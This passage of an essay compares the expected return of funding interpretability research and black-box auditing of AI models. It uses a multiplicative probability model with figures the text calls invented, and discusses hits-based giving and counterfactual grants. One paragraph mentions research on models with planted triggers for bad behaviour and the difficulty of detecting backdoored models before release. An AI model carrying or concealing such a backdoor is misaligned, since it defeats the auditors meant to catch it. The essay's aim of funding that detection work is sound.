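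This is probably the most explicit public estimate of where additional money should go that includes an interpretability group. It covers only one such group, and it does not imply that the field's share should triple. Other recipients' shares would also change. SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, would receive $780,000 of the first $5 million but $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which evaluates AI models, would receive $220,000 and then $990,000. The simulation weighted recommenders differently for the last $10 million, which may explain part of these changes.

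### A worked estimate of return

To compare research areas, a funder could estimate the chance that the money leads to something useful. One simple model multiplies three probabilities:

return per $10 million = (chance that the funding yields a working tool) × (chance that developers use it) × (chance that it catches a serious problem other methods miss)

Each probability assumes that the previous step has succeeded. The figures below are invented.

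| | Interpretability | Black-box auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a working tool | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Chance that developers use it | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Chance that it catches a serious problem others miss | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Return per $10 million | 0.0030 | 0.0032 |

With these figures, interpretability is much less likely than black-box auditing to produce a tool, but its tool would be five times as likely to catch a problem that other methods miss. Black-box auditing has a slightly higher return. If an interpretability tool's chance of catching such a problem were 0.20 instead of 0.10, interpretability's return would double to 0.0060 and exceed that of black-box auditing.

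Raising that chance from 0.10 to 0.11 would be enough, since 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.0033. Nobody can currently estimate it that precisely. Suppose researchers tested a tool on 56 models, as many as in AuditBench, and in six of them it caught a problem that everything else had missed. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 21%, giving a return between 0.0015 and 0.0064. To estimate a rate of 10% to within one percentage point, they would need about 3,500 test cases.

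The estimates may also be too optimistic, since Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic. This may inflate the estimate for interpretability more than the one for black-box auditing, because people can more easily misjudge a tool that does not exist yet. If the true chance of a working interpretability tool were 0.025, the return on interpretability would fall to 0.0015, less than half the return on black-box auditing.

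A funder would need a different kind of evidence for each probability.

To estimate the chance of a working tool, a funder could count how many of its interpretability grants from a given period produced a tool that met a standard fixed in advance, then divide by the total cost of those grants. It would have to do the same for black-box auditing. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call is a possible starting point, since enough time has passed to check the results. No funder appears to have published such a count.

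Developers have the best evidence on the **chance that a tool is used**. Google's misuse probes and Anthropic's system cards show that developers use some tools. Estimating the chance would also require a list of the working tools that developers tried and rejected or never tried, which nobody appears to have compiled.

Researchers are closest to measuring the chance that a tool catches a problem other tools miss. They could rerun AuditBench and compare an investigator that has only strong black-box tools with one that also has a white-box tool.

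In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy saw value in research on models with planted triggers for bad behaviour, which it compared to a "challenge trial" for safety methods. But it was most interested in methods that detect the trigger while a model is running. It gave lower priority to telling altered models from clean ones, which an auditor would need to do before release, because the problem is so difficult.

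Developers could also log serious problems in their own models, recording which method found each one and whether a team using other methods could find it independently. The log would cover real problems, but not those that every method missed.

The model would be incomplete even if someone filled in all the numbers. It doesn't count scientific understanding, trained researchers or savings on computing, although cheaper misuse detection is the clearest benefit developers have measured. It also assumes a single tool and doesn't account for the possibility that the next $10 million may do less good than the last. A return of 0.003 means that a funder would spend about $3.3 billion for each serious problem caught, and whether that is worth paying depends on how bad the problem would have been.

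An explicit payoff metric is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. Two funders who agree that interpretability has a 5% chance of producing a working tool may rank it differently because one thinks black-box methods will keep improving. They could then look for evidence on whether those methods will improve instead of arguing about interpretability in general.

### Why funders judge without such sums

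Philanthropists often defend relying on judgement by citing hits-based giving. In 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. It hoped that a few enormous successes would make up for many failures, as they do in venture capital. Its examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crop yields, which helped start the Green Revolution. It did not require strong evidence beforehand, because a funder that does will mostly support ideas that others have already explored and funded.

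On this view, one failed grant is almost no evidence about whether the funder chose well, but the results of a large group of grants are better evidence. If each of 40 independent grants had a 10% chance of a major success, the chance of no major successes would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. A funder with 40 failures should therefore doubt its forecasts. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, proposed studying how often this kind of giving pays off.

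Interpretability alone may provide too few grants for this test. The 2021 call eventually listed eight interpretability recipients. If each had a 10% chance of a major success, there would be a 43% chance that none had one. Their results are also unlikely to be independent, because several projects may rely on the same technique. A funder would have to combine many years of grants and decide what counts as a major success before seeing the results. Otherwise it could easily stretch the definition to include whatever its grantees had achieved.

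Long delays are also a problem, because a funder that waits for the final benefit may learn nothing in time to change its next budget. Coefficient Giving began supporting David Baker's work on protein design, one of its favourite examples, in 2017, seven years before Baker won a Nobel Prize.

Before making such a grant, staff could still forecast some earlier results. They might estimate the chance that another group will reproduce the main finding within two years, or that a developer will try the method within four. They could also record when they expect the research to become useful and how likely it is to be ready before the AI systems it is meant for. The chance of being ready in time would be a fourth probability in the model. If it were 50% for interpretability, the return would fall from 0.0030 to 0.0015.

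Funders also can't easily know what would have happened without a grant, as with the Long-Term Future Fund's support for SAE research. A funder could ask applicants in advance what they will do if it rejects them, and then follow those it rejects. The AI Security Institute, for example, could follow the 41 applicants that it shortlisted for the Alignment Project but did not fund. If most of them found money elsewhere and did the same work, some of the projects the institute funded would probably have happened without its grants too.

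A comparison of funded and rejected projects would favour the funded ones, since reviewers presumably chose the projects they thought were best. To avoid this, a funder could pick randomly among the applications it can't confidently rank, then compare the winners with the losers a few years later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of who would receive extra money could serve a similar purpose, because it identifies organisations that narrowly missed a larger grant.

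The strongest objection to metrics is probably that they distort research. Chanin warns that unreliable benchmarks lead researchers to pursue changes that only look like improvements and to miss real ones. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had a similar worry that its own staff would avoid good grants they expected to have trouble justifying in public, so it tried to separate the decision from the public explanation. A formula that set budgets would create much stronger incentives, since whole fields would gain or lose money according to their scores.

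Funders can reduce these incentives by recording results without tying the next grant directly to them. Staff could write down their forecasts privately and publish them a few years later, when nobody can adjust a project to match them. If a project needs a score, independent testers could use models that the researchers have not seen, as they did for TrojAI. They could also test the metric before anyone relies on it. Chanin's simplest check, which ran each test only five times on the same SAE, showed that some of the differences researchers might report were noise.
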